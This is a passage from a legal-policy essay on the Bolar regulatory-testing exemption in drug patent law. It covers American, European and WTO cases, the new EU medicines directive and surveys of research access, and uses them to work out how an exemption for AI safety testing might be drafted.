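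The last phrase, "a Federal law which regulates the manufacture, use, or sale of drugs", identifies the law under which someone submits the information. Read literally, it leaves out tests done only for a state or foreign regulator. The first Supreme Court case on the exemption was about this phrase, because the federal statute that regulates drugs also regulates many other things.

### Why medical devices came in

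In 1983 Eli Lilly's predecessor sued Medtronic over an implantable defibrillator, which gives the heart an electric shock when its rhythm fails. Medtronic replied that it was gathering information for the FDA. The trial judge held that the exemption did not apply to devices, and Medtronic lost before a jury and faced a permanent injunction. The Federal Circuit reversed. In *Eli Lilly and Co. v. Medtronic, Inc.*, Scalia (1990) agreed with the Federal Circuit, writing for six of the eight Supreme Court justices who took part.

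Lilly argued that "a Federal law which regulates" drugs meant only the sections of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on drugs. Medtronic argued that the phrase meant the whole Act, including the sections on devices. Scalia found Medtronic's reading somewhat more natural but admitted that it was hard to see why anyone would choose that wording. He wrote that no interpretation could make the clause "an elegant piece of statutory draftsmanship".

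Scalia relied more on the structure of the bargain. Congress had expressly made patents on medical devices eligible for the extension. If the exemption covered only drugs, owners of device patents would get the extension without being subject to the exemption. In the third row of the table above, which shows this case, the owner has 16 years without competition instead of the 11 it had before the reform. He thought it most implausible that Congress had set out to correct two distortions of the patent term and then made one of them worse.

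Justice Kennedy objected in dissent that nobody uses the phrase this way. Another federal statute preserves any state law "which regulates insurance", and no one thinks this preserves every provision of a state act that mentions insurance somewhere. He also saw a good economic reason to treat devices differently. A company can test a generic drug on a few healthy volunteers who would never have bought it, but a trial of a defibrillator uses patients who would otherwise have bought the patent owner's device.

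Lilly had made the same point and put the price of Medtronic's device at $17,000. Scalia answered that some drugs cost as much, such as a haemophilia treatment at $25,000 a year. His reply shows that price doesn't separate drugs from devices, but it only partly addresses Kennedy's concern about who takes part in the trial. That concern also applies to AI. A laboratory takes no customers from the developer by attacking a model on its own computers, but it may take many by offering the model free to 50,000 members of the public "as a trial".

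A footnote in Scalia's opinion is more useful to someone drafting an AI exemption than the dispute over devices. It explains why the exemption did not extend to patents on all the food, cosmetics and pesticides that the same Act also regulates. Scalia wrote that the Act only set general standards for these products. Sellers did not need approval, so they did not have to develop and submit information, and the exemption did not apply. When Congress began to require approval for new infant formula in 1986, the exemption automatically covered it, although Congress had not changed the patent statute.

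An AI exemption with the same wording would work the same way. It would protect no testers if the law required developers to keep their models reasonably safe but didn't require a filing. If a later law required a filing, the exemption would cover testers without a new debate about exclusive rights. Owners could reasonably dislike this, because a committee writing safety rules would be changing the extent of their property rights, perhaps without noticing.

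### Why failed experiments came in

*Merck v. Integra*, the case in which Judge Newman dissented on appeal in 2003, concerned how early in a project the exemption begins. In 1988 Merck began funding David Cheresh's research at the Scripps Research Institute on angiogenesis, the growth of new blood vessels, which many tumours depend on. Cheresh discovered that blocking certain receptors on the cells of growing vessels could stop angiogenesis. In 1994 he reversed tumour growth in chicken embryos, first with his own antibody and then with a peptide that Merck supplied.

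In 1995 Merck pledged $6 million for three more years of work, which was meant to end with an application to begin human trials. Scripps compared how well three closely related peptides worked, how toxic they were and how they behaved in animals, and in 1997 it picked the most promising. Integra, whose patents covered the peptides, sued in 1996. A jury awarded it $15 million, which the trial court later cut to $6.375 million.

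The Federal Circuit majority had ruled against Merck because the experiments were meant to find a drug candidate and did not supply information to the FDA. In *Merck KGaA v. Integra Lifesciences I, Ltd.* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in another opinion by Scalia.

He first dealt with the stage of the research. An application to start human trials must include results from animal tests, so the exemption has to cover some work done before any human takes the drug. Integra argued that at this stage the FDA cares only about safety. But the agency weighs risks against benefits, and may allow a trial of a fairly dangerous drug if it seems likely to help with a serious disease. The agency therefore needs evidence that a drug works and how, as well as evidence of harm.

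The Court then considered experiments on compounds that are never submitted to the FDA. Scientists run tests because they do not know which candidate will succeed. If the exemption protected only work on the candidate that succeeded, a company could not know whether it was infringing until the project ended. Only generic companies could safely rely on such a rule, since they copy a drug that the FDA has already approved. Congress had not limited the exemption to them, so the Court read it to leave "adequate space for experimentation and failure".

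By the same reasoning, the exemption also covers experiments whose data a company leaves out of its application. Under FDA rules, the amount of information needed depends on factors such as the drug's novelty and suspected risks, so a company cannot tell in advance exactly which results the agency will want. An experiment qualifies if there is a reasonable basis for believing it will produce the types of information relevant to an application.

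The Court also said that the exemption does not cover basic research on a compound by someone who neither intends to develop a particular drug nor reasonably believes that the compound will have the effect they want. The Court gave no opinion on patented research tools. It left the lower court to review the evidence again under the correct test and did not declare Merck the winner.

Cheresh's first years of work look more like basic research than his comparison of the three peptides does. The trial judge excused nearly all of Merck's acts before 1995 under the judge-made research defence, but that was before *Madey*. A scientist who did the same early work today might have no defence, even though the later, exempt tests would never have happened without that work.

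### How an AI safety test differs from a drug test

AI safety testers have a better claim to an exemption than Bolar had when it comes to competition with the patent owner. A generic company tests its own copy of a drug so that it can sell that copy in competition with the owner. A safety tester examines how the owner's own product behaves and usually sells nothing that competes with it. The owner may lose sales if the tester publishes a fault, but no patent statute protects an owner against that kind of loss.

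They also have less reason to use one. A generic company pays for its tests because it expects to make money from the drug afterwards, and the 180-day exclusivity increases the potential profit for the first challenger. A university that finds a dangerous fault in a model gets a publication instead. Removing the threat of a lawsuit led to many generic drug tests because companies could profit from selling the drugs. The same change in AI law might lead to few safety tests unless somebody also paid for them.

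The Bolar exemption depends on the regulator having a rough idea of what information it needs. FDA rules require data on a drug's pharmacology, toxicity and behaviour in the body, so a judge can compare a disputed experiment with that list. AI rules are often much less specific. If a law only requires a company to describe how it manages serious risks, a tester can argue that almost any experiment is relevant to that description, and a developer can argue that none is. There was less uncertainty in *Merck*, because everyone knew what types of information the FDA considered and was unsure only about how much it would need.

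A drafter could solve this by having the regulator publish a list of the kinds of evidence it considers, such as the results of attempts to remove a model's safeguards. The list should describe subjects rather than particular tests, because a tester limited to 500 official prompts would learn only whether the developer had trained the model to pass them.

Drugs and AI models also differ in timescale. For the antibiotic Nuzyra, the FDA counted 4,118 days of testing (more than 11 years) and 243 days of review in its *Determination of Regulatory Review Period for Purposes of Patent Extension; Nuzyra Tablets* (2023). The drug statute's exemption matters mostly near the end of a patent, when generic companies prepare to enter the market. An AI exemption has to work from the day of release, and in practice sooner, because after two years nobody may be using the model that a finding concerns.

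### An auditor who files and a researcher who does not

Suppose Congress gives developers an exclusive right to copy, run and alter their trained models, and adds an exemption in the style of section 271(e)(1). The exemption covers uses reasonably related to developing and submitting information under a federal law that regulates AI. Another federal law requires a hospital group to file an independent safety audit before it lets a model advise doctors on prescriptions.

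A hospital group chooses an open-weight model and hires an auditor. The auditor copies the weights and tries 40 ways to make the model recommend a dangerous dose, 31 of which fail. The auditor also fine-tunes a copy to see how easily an intruder could remove the model's warnings, and records the activations that accompany bad advice. The filing describes the nine methods that worked and the fine-tuning, but leaves out the activations because they proved uninformative.

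If the developer sues, the auditor should win. The filing is compulsory, and each experiment could reasonably have produced something worth including in it. Under the reasoning in *Merck*, the 31 failures and the unused recordings have the same protection as the results in the filing. The auditor's fee is irrelevant. But the trial judge in *Merck* told the jury to consider each activity separately. The same approach would apply here, so if the auditor also used its copy of the model to write software for other clients, that use would infringe.

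The need for an exemption is less clear when the developer is the one who has to file with the regulator. An auditor hired by the developer already has permission, so it needs an exemption only if the developer withdraws that permission after seeing early results it dislikes. The exemption should then let the auditor finish the tests on the copy it has. It should also let the auditor send the results directly to the regulator, because otherwise the developer could defeat the exemption by refusing to submit them.

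Now suppose a doctoral student downloads the same model as the auditor and runs the same 40 attacks. She wants to understand how fine-tuning removes a model's warnings and plans to publish a paper. No law requires her to file anything, so her experiments don't relate to a submission, and a court would probably class them with the basic research that falls outside the exemption under *Merck*.

A student could email her paper to the regulator, but a judge might well doubt that an unrequested email is a submission "under" a federal law. If it were, a company could distil a rival's model and claim the exemption by emailing the regulator three pages about the model's safety. The regulator could instead open a formal channel for voluntary reports and state what a report must contain, which would protect a student who planned from the start to write one.

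That would still leave out much interpretability research. A regulator can only ask about dangers that someone has already thought of, and people who study models without a checklist are well placed to find others. A Bolar-style exemption gives a tester more certainty than any other type of exemption if the tester can point to a filing. It would work best alongside a European-style exemption for research on the AI model itself, and would be a poor replacement for one.

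### What a developer would receive in exchange

Drug companies had a specific loss for which Congress could compensate them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* notes that companies can sell almost all other products without government approval and so benefit from the full patent term, while drug companies use up part of it waiting for the FDA. An AI developer who can release a model without approval loses no patent time this way and has no similar claim to compensation.

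If a future law made developers wait for approval, a longer term would be a poor way to compensate them for the delay. A regulator that took six months to review a model with a commercial life of 18 months would take away a third of the developer's sales period. Adding six months to the end of a ten-year right would give the developer nothing, because its customers would have moved to newer models years earlier.

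The procedure for early lawsuits would transfer no better. A 30-month stay would outlast the model being tested. Even the 45-day notice period would create a problem that drug law does not have, because a developer who knows a test is coming can change a hosted model before it starts.

Developers might value other things more, such as time to repair a fault before the tester publishes it, or a rule like drug companies' data exclusivity that stops competitors from using a developer's confidential filings to build their own models. A ban on commercial use of student models from exempt experiments would also ease developers' fear of distillation.

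How much Congress must offer developers in return for a research exemption depends on when it passes one. The 1984 exemption limited patents that companies already held, and Lilly later argued that an exemption covering devices might be an unconstitutional taking of property. Scalia saw no reason to decide that question, because the same objection would have applied to some drugs. If Congress creates an exclusive right in trained models and includes the research exemption from the start, the new right is itself what developers receive in return, and they can see its limit when they invest. If Congress adds the exemption ten years later, it will be limiting a right developers already hold and will have to offer them something else.

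## Setting the limits: suppliers, tools, later monitoring and mixed motives

A company that tests a drug for a regulator usually relies on other firms, which may make the active ingredient or sell the laboratory instruments. The company may keep testing after approval, and it is usually looking for customers and investors at the same time. Section 271(e)(1) exempts uses reasonably related to a regulatory filing, and American judges have had to decide which of these activities qualify. European judges worked from a vaguer rule, which the EU voted to replace in 2026.

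### Who may supply the tester

Shire sold Vyvanse, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Several generic companies applied for approval to sell copies, and Johnson Matthey supplied them with the active ingredient. Shire sued both the applicants and the supplier. The trial court held that Johnson Matthey had induced infringement, meaning it had knowingly encouraged others to infringe. The appeals court, the Federal Circuit, reversed that ruling in *Shire v. Amneal* (2015).

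LexBlog reports that the judges reasoned that Johnson Matthey had only provided material for the applicants to use in obtaining approval. The exemption therefore protected it, although it was not seeking approval itself. This reasoning would not cover a supplier that shipped tonnes of the ingredient for a commercial launch before the patent expired.

European courts disagreed about a similar sale. The Japanese company Astellas held a patent on solifenacin, the active ingredient in its bladder drug Vesicare. The Polish manufacturer Polpharma made the ingredient and supplied 30.5 kilograms of it to Hexal, a German generic drug company. According to the Swedish law firm Setterwalls (2014), Polpharma advertised the ingredient on its website and in journals, but said it had sold to Hexal on condition that Hexal use it only for approval studies. Astellas sued in Poland and Germany.

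The EU rule at the time, Article 10(6) of the medicines directive, exempted the studies needed for a generic's approval and "the consequential practical requirements". The courts had to decide whether buying the ingredient from another company was one of those requirements. Poland's Supreme Court held in October 2013 that it was not. *Application of the Bolar Exception* (2025), a research paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, reports that the court saw the exemption as a privilege at the patent owner's expense, which should therefore protect only the company that carries out the tests. The judges also thought that any control over what a customer did with the ingredient would be illusory.

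A trial court in Düsseldorf had also ruled against Polpharma. It required a supplier to have its own interest in the tests, as a kind of co-organiser, and did not think contractual limits on the customer were enough. The Düsseldorf appeal court was more sympathetic. It pointed out that many small generic companies cannot make active ingredients, so a strict rule would send them to suppliers in countries without a patent.

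The appeal court would have protected a supplier who could reasonably expect the customer to use the ingredient for exempt tests. Relevant evidence included the customer's business and past reliability, the quantity, and how soon the patent expired. For actual deliveries, the court would also have required a contract with penalties for misuse. It referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which never answered because Astellas withdrew its German claims.

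Joseph Straus, a patent scholar, thinks even the appeal court asked too much of suppliers. A generic company that changes its ingredient supplier after approval must amend its authorisation, so it usually keeps the supplier whose ingredient it tested. Straus infers that Polpharma's sale was an investment in business that would begin after the patent expired, rather than a commercial activity in its own right. The same fact explains why Astellas objected, since Polpharma was winning future customers while the patent was in force. But the Polish rule favours companies large enough to make their own ingredients, and a company's size has no bearing on whether its tests deserve protection.

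AI testers depend on suppliers even more than generic drug companies do. A university that runs an ablation experiment on an open-weight model will often rent processors from a cloud company, whose machines store and run the weights. If an exclusive right covers those acts and the exemption protects only the researcher, the developer could sue the cloud company, which would probably stop accepting this work. An AI exemption should therefore cover anyone who supplies computing, copies or labour for an exempt test, including a contractor who runs it for a fee.

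The Düsseldorf precautions would be impractical for an ordinary cloud host, which usually doesn't know what its customers are running. The host would only need to act once it learns that a customer's use is not exempt. The precautions are better suited to a company that strips the safeguards from a model and sells the altered weights to red teams. Weights are much easier to pass on than solifenacin, so the seller should know who the buyer is and what the test is for.

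### Testing equipment and research tools

*Merck v. Integra* left open whether the American exemption covers patented research tools. The Federal Circuit partly answered that question in *Proveris v. Innovasystems* (2008). Proveris had a patent on a system for measuring the shape and pattern of the spray from inhalers and nasal spray devices. Innovasystems sold a competing machine, the Optical Spray Analyzer, to drug companies, which used it to produce data for the FDA. Innovasystems argued that the exemption covered its sales because its customers used the machine for regulatory filings.

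The court disagreed, because neither of the patent-term distortions that Scalia had described in *Eli Lilly v. Medtronic* affected spray analysers. Innovasystems did not need FDA approval to sell its machine, so only the patent kept it out of the market. Proveris had not lost any of its patent term waiting for FDA approval.

*Proveris* is consistent with *Shire*. Both defendants sold something to companies preparing FDA applications, but Johnson Matthey supplied the drug under review, while Innovasystems supplied an instrument for examining other companies' drugs. *AbTox v. Exitron* (1997) weakens the court's argument from symmetry, because the Federal Circuit had applied the exemption there to a type of medical device whose patents could not be extended. The better reason for the result is that drug companies were the natural customers for Innovasystems's instrument.

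*Proveris* concerned a company that sold a tool. It left more doubt about companies that use such a tool in their own tests. Allele Biotechnology raised that issue in October 2020. It owned a patent on mNeonGreen, a protein that glows green. Researchers can add the gene for such a protein to a virus so that infected cells glow under a microscope. If they first mix the virus with blood from a vaccinated person and fewer cells glow, the vaccine has probably produced antibodies that block infection.

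Allele sued Pfizer and BioNTech in California for using the protein mNeonGreen to test their Covid-19 vaccine, and sued Regeneron in New York over tests of its antibody treatment. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the tests were plainly meant for the FDA. In May 2021 the California judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge reasoned that mNeonGreen was a research tool that needed no approval itself, so it was not the kind of "patented invention" the regulatory-testing exemption covers. The companies settled early the next year, before an appeals court could consider the question.

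Pfizer has a fair argument from the statute, which refers to "a patented invention" and does not exclude tools. The practical case for Allele is stronger, because a company that makes a fluorescent protein for laboratories has almost no customers besides them, and Pfizer could have asked for a licence. But an owner who refuses to license a tool that everyone needs could delay an urgent test, and the exemption does not solve that problem. The Swiss right to a licence at a court-set price would have let Pfizer continue testing while paying Allele.

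For AI, these cases suggest exempting the use of the model under test, which testers can't replace with another, but not the use of their other tools. If a red team uses another company's patented software to generate attacks, or a protected model only to score the answers, the owner of that software or model should be able to charge for its use. A company that builds and sells an evaluation product containing a copy of someone else's model is in much the same position as Innovasystems, even if every customer is a safety tester.

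### Work after approval

The Federal Circuit has changed its position on whether the exemption covers tests on products already on the market. In *Classen v. Biogen* (2011), Classen Immunotherapies had patents on comparing vaccination schedules to find the one with the lowest risk of immune disorders such as type 1 diabetes. It accused Biogen and GlaxoSmithKline of infringing by taking part in a study of childhood vaccines and diabetes. The companies said the exemption covered them because they had to give the FDA information about side effects.

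Judge Newman, writing for the majority, held that the exemption does not cover information a company routinely reports to the FDA long after approval. Congress wanted to speed up the approval of competing products, and these vaccines had been on sale for years. Judge Kimberly Moore dissented, arguing that nothing in the statute limits the exemption to work before approval.

A year later Moore wrote the majority opinion in *Momenta v. Amphastar* (2012), and Judge Rader, who had joined the majority in *Classen*, dissented. The case concerned enoxaparin, a blood thinner made up of sugar chains of different lengths, which makes it hard to prove that a generic version matches the original. Momenta held a patent on a method of checking the mixture for a characteristic ring structure. Amphastar won approval for its generic in September 2011, and Momenta sued within days, alleging that Amphastar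 used the method on every batch it sold. The trial judge issued an injunction.

The Federal Circuit lifted the injunction. It held that the exemption can apply after approval, and that keeping batch records for FDA inspectors counts as submitting information, even if the company never sends them to the agency. Judge Moore distinguished *Classen* because the FDA required Amphastar to run its tests to keep its drug on the market. This distinction is hard to accept, since regulators often require the most routine tests.

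When the case returned as *Momenta v. Teva* (2015), the court reached the opposite result, holding that checking each batch during commercial production is not reasonably related to developing and submitting information for the FDA. According to Judge Lourie's account in a later case, the court decided that following its 2012 ruling "would result in manifest injustice". Under that ruling, a patent on a quality-control test would have been nearly worthless, because the FDA requires manufacturers to control quality and every infringer could have cited that requirement.

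The three decisions can be reconciled in part. Routine work that lets a company continue making and selling an approved product falls outside the exemption. The 2015 court accepted that a company can still make exempt submissions after approval, such as an application to sell the drug for a new disease or a report of new research results. Moore's view that approval is not a cut-off date therefore holds in part, but the 2012 ruling on batch records no longer stands. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a safety study that the FDA orders because of a suspected side effect, since such a study is neither routine nor an application to sell anything.

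AI needs more monitoring after release than these cases would allow. Developers update models, users find new ways to attack them, and connecting a model to email or a bank account creates risks that nobody could test beforehand. Suppose a law requires a hospital group to have an auditor run the same safety tests every month on the open-weight model it uses. Under the 2015 *Momenta* ruling, the developer could argue that the monthly tests are routine compliance and so not exempt, even though only repeated tests would show that an update had made the model's advice worse.

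The reason for the ruling doesn't apply to an outside auditor. Amphastar used the patented method to make a product that competed with the patent owner's own generic, while the auditor examines the developer's model and sells no competing model. An AI exemption should therefore cover routine monitoring and continue after a model is released or approved. It should still exclude the hospital's ordinary use of the model, or the hospital could log the model's advice to doctors, call the whole service "monitoring" and stop paying for it.

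### Mixed motives and the word "solely"

Edwards, which had fought CoreValve in Britain over artificial heart valves, later sued the Indian company Meril over a similar product, Myval. Meril had approval to sell Myval in India and Europe but not yet in the United States. In September 2019 an employee flew to San Francisco for a medical conference with two sample valves in a bag. He kept the bag in his hotel closet and later in a storage room at the conference, and nobody took the valves out. A colleague then carried them to Europe. Edwards sued within weeks, because importing a patented device can infringe even if nobody uses it.

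Meril said it had brought the valves to help recruit doctors for an American clinical trial. Edwards said the valves were sales tools, and pointed to Meril's instructions to its staff. The instructions prohibited sales at the conference and sales for the American market, but included the line "You can make offer for other countries."

In *Edwards Lifesciences Corporation v. Meril Life Sciences Pvt. Ltd* (2024), two of the three Federal Circuit judges ruled for Meril without a trial. Before the conference, Meril had planned a clinical trial, contacted the FDA and hired a consultant for its submission. Many doctors who might run the clinical trial attended the conference, and Meril sold nothing there. Judge Kara Stoll, for the majority, held that importing the valves was therefore reasonably related to a future FDA submission, whatever else Meril had hoped to do with them.

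The statute covers acts "solely for uses reasonably related" to such a submission. Stoll read "solely" to mean that each infringing act must have a use reasonably related to a submission, though that use may also have other purposes. She relied on *Amgen v. Hospira* (2019), in which Hospira made 21 batches of a patented drug substance before approval. The trial judge told the jury to consider each batch separately and to disregard any additional purpose if making that batch was reasonably related to an FDA submission. The jury decided that the exemption covered seven of the batches and awarded Amgen $70 million for infringement.

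Judge Alan Lourie thought his colleagues had read the word "solely" out of the statute. He took it to mean alone, not "partially" or "jointly", so a court must ask whether the company also had a commercial purpose. A 1984 House report had defended the exemption against the charge that it took patent owners' property. The report described the interference with their rights as minimal because a generic company could only test the drug, not market it. Lourie argued that this defense holds only if the exemption excludes other purposes. He would have sent the case to trial, and he urged the full court to restore the word's meaning.

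Edwards asked for that rehearing. The court refused without an opinion in August 2024, according to *Federal Circuit Reaffirms Scope of Safe Harbor Defense to Patent Infringement*, an article by Fenwick, which represented Meril. In January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Court turns down most petitions, and its refusal does not endorse the ruling, though Haug Partners' *The Sole Meaning of “Solely”* (2025) suggests that it indicated support for a broad exemption.

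Lourie's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "solely" better but would be hard to apply. Every company that tests a drug hopes to sell it, and most will show good results to investors. If any commercial purpose defeated the exemption, "solely" would exclude most drug testing, as it excluded most university research in *Madey*. Stoll's rule avoids this by relying on facts that outsiders can check, such as contact with the regulator and who attended the conference. But it also lets a company with one plausible regulatory use pursue several other uses under the exemption.

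That weakness matters more for AI because testers can use the results to train another model. In *AbTox*, a device maker had allegedly run its tests to attract customers and a buyer for its technology. The Federal Circuit held that these motives were irrelevant, since the statute lets a company use its test data for more than FDA approval. A patient's blood pressure readings do not contain the drug, so the patent owner loses little when a company reuses them. But a safety test of a language model produces the model's own replies, and a company can train a student model on them, which is called distillation. An AI exemption that copied *AbTox* would let anyone distill a model as long as they also filed a safety report.

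Drafters could apply Stoll's approach to the testing itself and a stricter rule to its outputs. A red team that tested a model partly to win clients would keep the exemption and could mention the published findings in its advertising. A developer could test a competitor's model for dangerous behaviour even though it would welcome finding some. But neither could use the recorded replies, activations or altered weights to build a commercial model.

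Under *Jazz v. Avadel* (2025), even a company that has lost an infringement case can rely on the exemption for new tests. Jazz had won a patent verdict over Lumryz, Avadel's narcolepsy drug. The trial judge let Avadel keep selling it for narcolepsy, but barred the company from starting new clinical trials or seeking approval for idiopathic hypersomnia, another disorder causing excessive sleepiness. The Federal Circuit lifted the ban on new trials, because the patent statute forbids injunctions against exempt acts, and told the judge to reconsider the ban on seeking approval. Similarly, a court that stopped an AI company from selling a distilled model should not be able to stop it from running genuine safety tests on the original model.

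An exemption for AI safety research should apply in every forum that can enforce the exclusive right, and testers should have a quick way to get a court to confirm that it covers their work. In the dispute behind *Ascendis v. BioMarin* (2026), BioMarin complained to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block infringing imports, about an experimental Ascendis drug for a form of dwarfism. Ascendis then went to a federal court for a declaration that the regulatory-testing exemption covered its activities. A large drug company can afford to argue the same defence in two places, but a small AI laboratory might drop the research instead.

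### Europe's new rule for medicines

The 2004 European rule at issue in *Polpharma* had other gaps. It covered studies for generic medicines and close relatives such as biosimilars, which are near-copies of drugs made in living cells, but did not mention studies for entirely new drugs. *Application of the Bolar Exception* explains that the rule also did not define the "practical requirements" it exempted, and that member states put it into national law in different ways.

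Germany exempted work done to get any medicine approved, new or generic, inside or outside the EU, while the Netherlands stayed close to the directive's text. A study that was lawful in Germany could therefore infringe a patent in the Netherlands. Companies could run their trials in a country that allowed them, but they had to pay lawyers to identify one, and a study with hospitals in several countries had to satisfy the strictest of their laws.

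Other steps also follow approval before a drug is sold. In many European countries, one public body decides whether the drug is worth its price (health technology assessment) and another decides how much the health service will pay. Hospitals then buy medicines through tenders. If a generic company can't start these procedures until the patent expires, the patent owner keeps the market for months longer, just as Roche would have kept it through the FDA's approval process.

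Article 85 of the new medicines directive deals with these later steps. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Council and Parliament agree on the EU Pharma Package*, the text that negotiators agreed exempts studies, trials and other activities necessary for approval of medicines, for health technology assessment, and for pricing and reimbursement. The Council of the EU's *‘Pharma package’* (2025) adds that the exemption includes submissions for procurement tenders. The European Commission's 2023 draft made clear that commercial suppliers of active ingredients could rely on the exemption, which would have answered the Düsseldorf court's question in Polpharma's favour.

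*The EU Pharmaceutical Package* mentions a further protection, which bars officials from refusing, suspending or revoking a decision within the exemption's scope on the grounds that the original drug is still under patent. A pricing authority therefore does not have to judge a patent dispute before considering a generic company's figures.

The Parliament wanted a broad exemption, while the Council, which represents national governments, was wary of including business activities. According to the International Bar Association's *The Bolar exemption in European pharmaceutical law*, the Parliament largely prevailed, but with a clear limit that nobody may use the product commercially during the term of protection. This limit will be hardest to apply to tenders. A company that offers a hospital a price and delivery date is preparing to sell, and the patent owner may want an injunction before the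 first delivery. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, the new rule will probably make it harder for owners to get an injunction from the Unified Patent Court on the ground that infringement is imminent.

The EU has formally adopted the directive. Governments approved it in September 2026, and EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from a European network for children's medicines research, reports that Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November. The Official Journal published it on 3 December as Directive 2026/2649. It enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most provisions apply from December 2028. Some measures in the package start earlier, according to Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), so a company that wants to rely on Article 85 before December 2028 would need to check that article's date. Member states have to write the directive into national law,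 which could produce new differences between countries, though fewer than the old text allowed.

One defect of an AI exemption tied to a regulator is that other bodies also need to know whether a model is safe. A hospital choosing between two models, a city running a tender and an insurer pricing a policy may all ask for tests before anyone files anything with a regulator. A statute could fix this by listing these recipients, as Article 85 lists several decisions after approval. The statute should also let officials accept a test report even if the developer says that the tester infringed its rights.

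However, "necessary" would be a poor choice for AI. A developer could argue that the hospital auditor's 31 failed attacks were unnecessary because the nine successful ones proved the point. The looser American phrase "reasonably related" better suits research whose results nobody can predict.

### Testing and stockpiling

The limit on commercial use has an international precedent. In *Canada – Pharmaceutical Patents* (2000), a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel considered two exceptions in Canada's Patent Act. One let generic companies make and use a patented drug to obtain regulatory approval. The other let them make and stockpile the drug during the last six months of the patent, so they could sell it on the day the patent expired. The European Communities complained that both exceptions broke TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property.

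Article 30 of TRIPS allows exceptions to patent rights if they are limited, do not unreasonably conflict with normal exploitation of the patent, and do not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests, taking account of the interests of others. The panel held that the testing exception met all three conditions. It was limited because it covered only what approval required. A company might need to make large quantities to show that its manufacturing was reliable, but the panel accepted this as long as there was "no commercial use of the resulting end products".

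On the second condition, the panel reasoned that the extra months of monopoly after a patent expires are an accidental result of combining patent law with drug regulation, and so are not part of the patent's normal exploitation. On the third, Europe argued that owners who had lost patent time to the approval process had a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from testing. The panel found that governments disagreed too much about that interest for it to count as legitimate, even though several had extended patents to compensate for the lost time.

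The stockpiling exception failed the first condition. Canada had set no limit on how much a company could make, so in the panel's view the exception took away too much of the patent owner's right to stop others from manufacturing. Canada then dropped the stockpiling exception and kept the testing exception.

Carlos Correa, a scholar of patents and medicines, objected that the panel measured how much of the legal right an exception removed, not how much money the owner lost. Stockpiled pills take no customers from the owner until the patent expires and they can be sold. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute argue in a declaration that the three conditions should be judged together, and that even stockpiling may be acceptable if it is proportionate to its purpose. The EU itself has moved towards Canada's position. Since 2019, it has let generic companies make and store medicines during the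 last six months of a supplementary protection certificate, which extends protection for a drug after its patent expires.

Article 30 applies to patents, so it would not directly restrict an exemption from a new right in trained models. The distinction between testing and stockpiling would still be useful, but a limit on quantity would not work for AI. A company must make and store every pill it stockpiles, but it can supply all its customers from a single copy of a model's weights. The number of copies is therefore poor evidence of whether a tester intends to study the model or sell it.

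A drafter could instead apply the panel's condition about end products by extending the ban on commercial use of student models to copies and altered versions. The simplest rule would forbid the commercial service but not preparations for it, because a safety laboratory and a company planning a launch may both have a fine-tuned model stored on a server. The developer would lose no customers to a stored copy, and it could sue as soon as somebody offered that copy to the public.

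## Checking whether exclusive rights and exemptions changed research

People who dispute the wording of an exemption assume that the wording changes what researchers do. Economists and sociologists have tested parts of that assumption, mostly in biomedical research. They asked scientists how patents affected their work and studied cases in which an exclusive right ended or loosened for some discoveries but not for similar ones. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of a research exemption on its own. But these studies show how much exclusive rights hold research back, which is the upper limit on how much an exemption could help.

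### What scientists did after Madey

In 2002 the Federal Circuit left American universities with almost no experimental use defence. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then funded a survey on whether patents obstruct biomedical research. Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005) reported the results in *Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research*. In autumn 2004 they posted questionnaires to 1,125 scientists at universities, hospitals, non-profit institutes and government laboratories, whom they called academics, and to 563 in industry. 414 academics replied, a response rate of 40% after excluding people who had died, retired or moved.

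Only 5% of the academics regularly checked whether anything they used in their research was patented, and only 2% had started checking in the two years since *Madey*. Universities were more worried than their staff, and 22% of respondents had received a warning from their institution to respect patents, compared with 15% who remembered getting one five years earlier. The warnings made little difference, since 5.9% of those who received one checked for patents, compared with 4.5% of those who didn't.

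Of the 381 academics who answered the question, 32 believed they had used someone else's patented knowledge in the previous two years. Most of them asked the owner for permission, and five went ahead without asking. Five of the 32 had to delay an experiment by more than a month and four changed their approach, but nobody abandoned a project. Of the 23 people who answered a question about cost, 22 paid the owner nothing and one paid no more than $100.

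Scientists had much more trouble getting physical materials and unpublished data from other laboratories. Of the academics Walsh and colleagues surveyed, 19% said they had not received what they most recently requested. Over two years, failed requests to other academics delayed an average of 0.68 projects per researcher and ended 0.22. Laboratories refused mainly because supplying the material took time and money, or because the person asking was a scientific rival. They were no more likely to refuse if the material was patented.

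About 40% of requests for materials came with a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets conditions on what the recipient may do. Of the agreements scientists signed, 26% restricted publication and 29% gave the supplier some claim on later discoveries. Research stopped for more than a month in 8% of cases where scientists requested materials, compared with 1% where only a patent was involved.

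The survey also covered projects that scientists had seriously considered and then dropped. Lack of money was an important reason for 62% of them, the terms demanded for materials or other inputs for 10%, and patents for 3%.

These figures have several weaknesses. Most of the scientists who received the questionnaire did not return it, although a check of 200 names found that those who replied held about as many patents as those who did not. People may also remember being refused better than they remember refusing others. Laboratories that supplied materials said they turned down about 7% of requests, while laboratories that requested materials said 18% of their requests were turned down. A scientist who never looks for patents also cannot know whether a university lawyer or a funder steered a project away from one.

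The industry scientists were more likely to look for patents, find them and suffer adverse effects as a result. In addition, 30% of their most recent requests for materials were unsuccessful. The survey therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion, which Cohen and Walsh also reached, that in academic laboratories owners seldom use patents to exclude others, and can exclude them more easily by keeping something secret or declining to share it.

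### Gene data under contract and genes under patent

Surveys depend on what people notice and remember, so economists have looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the rules for some discoveries but not for similar ones.

The race to sequence the human genome, or read the order of the chemical units in human DNA, produced one such event. The public Human Genome Project released its data for free. Celera, a private company, published a draft in 2001 and stopped sequencing. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Until then, 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known, were available only from Celera.

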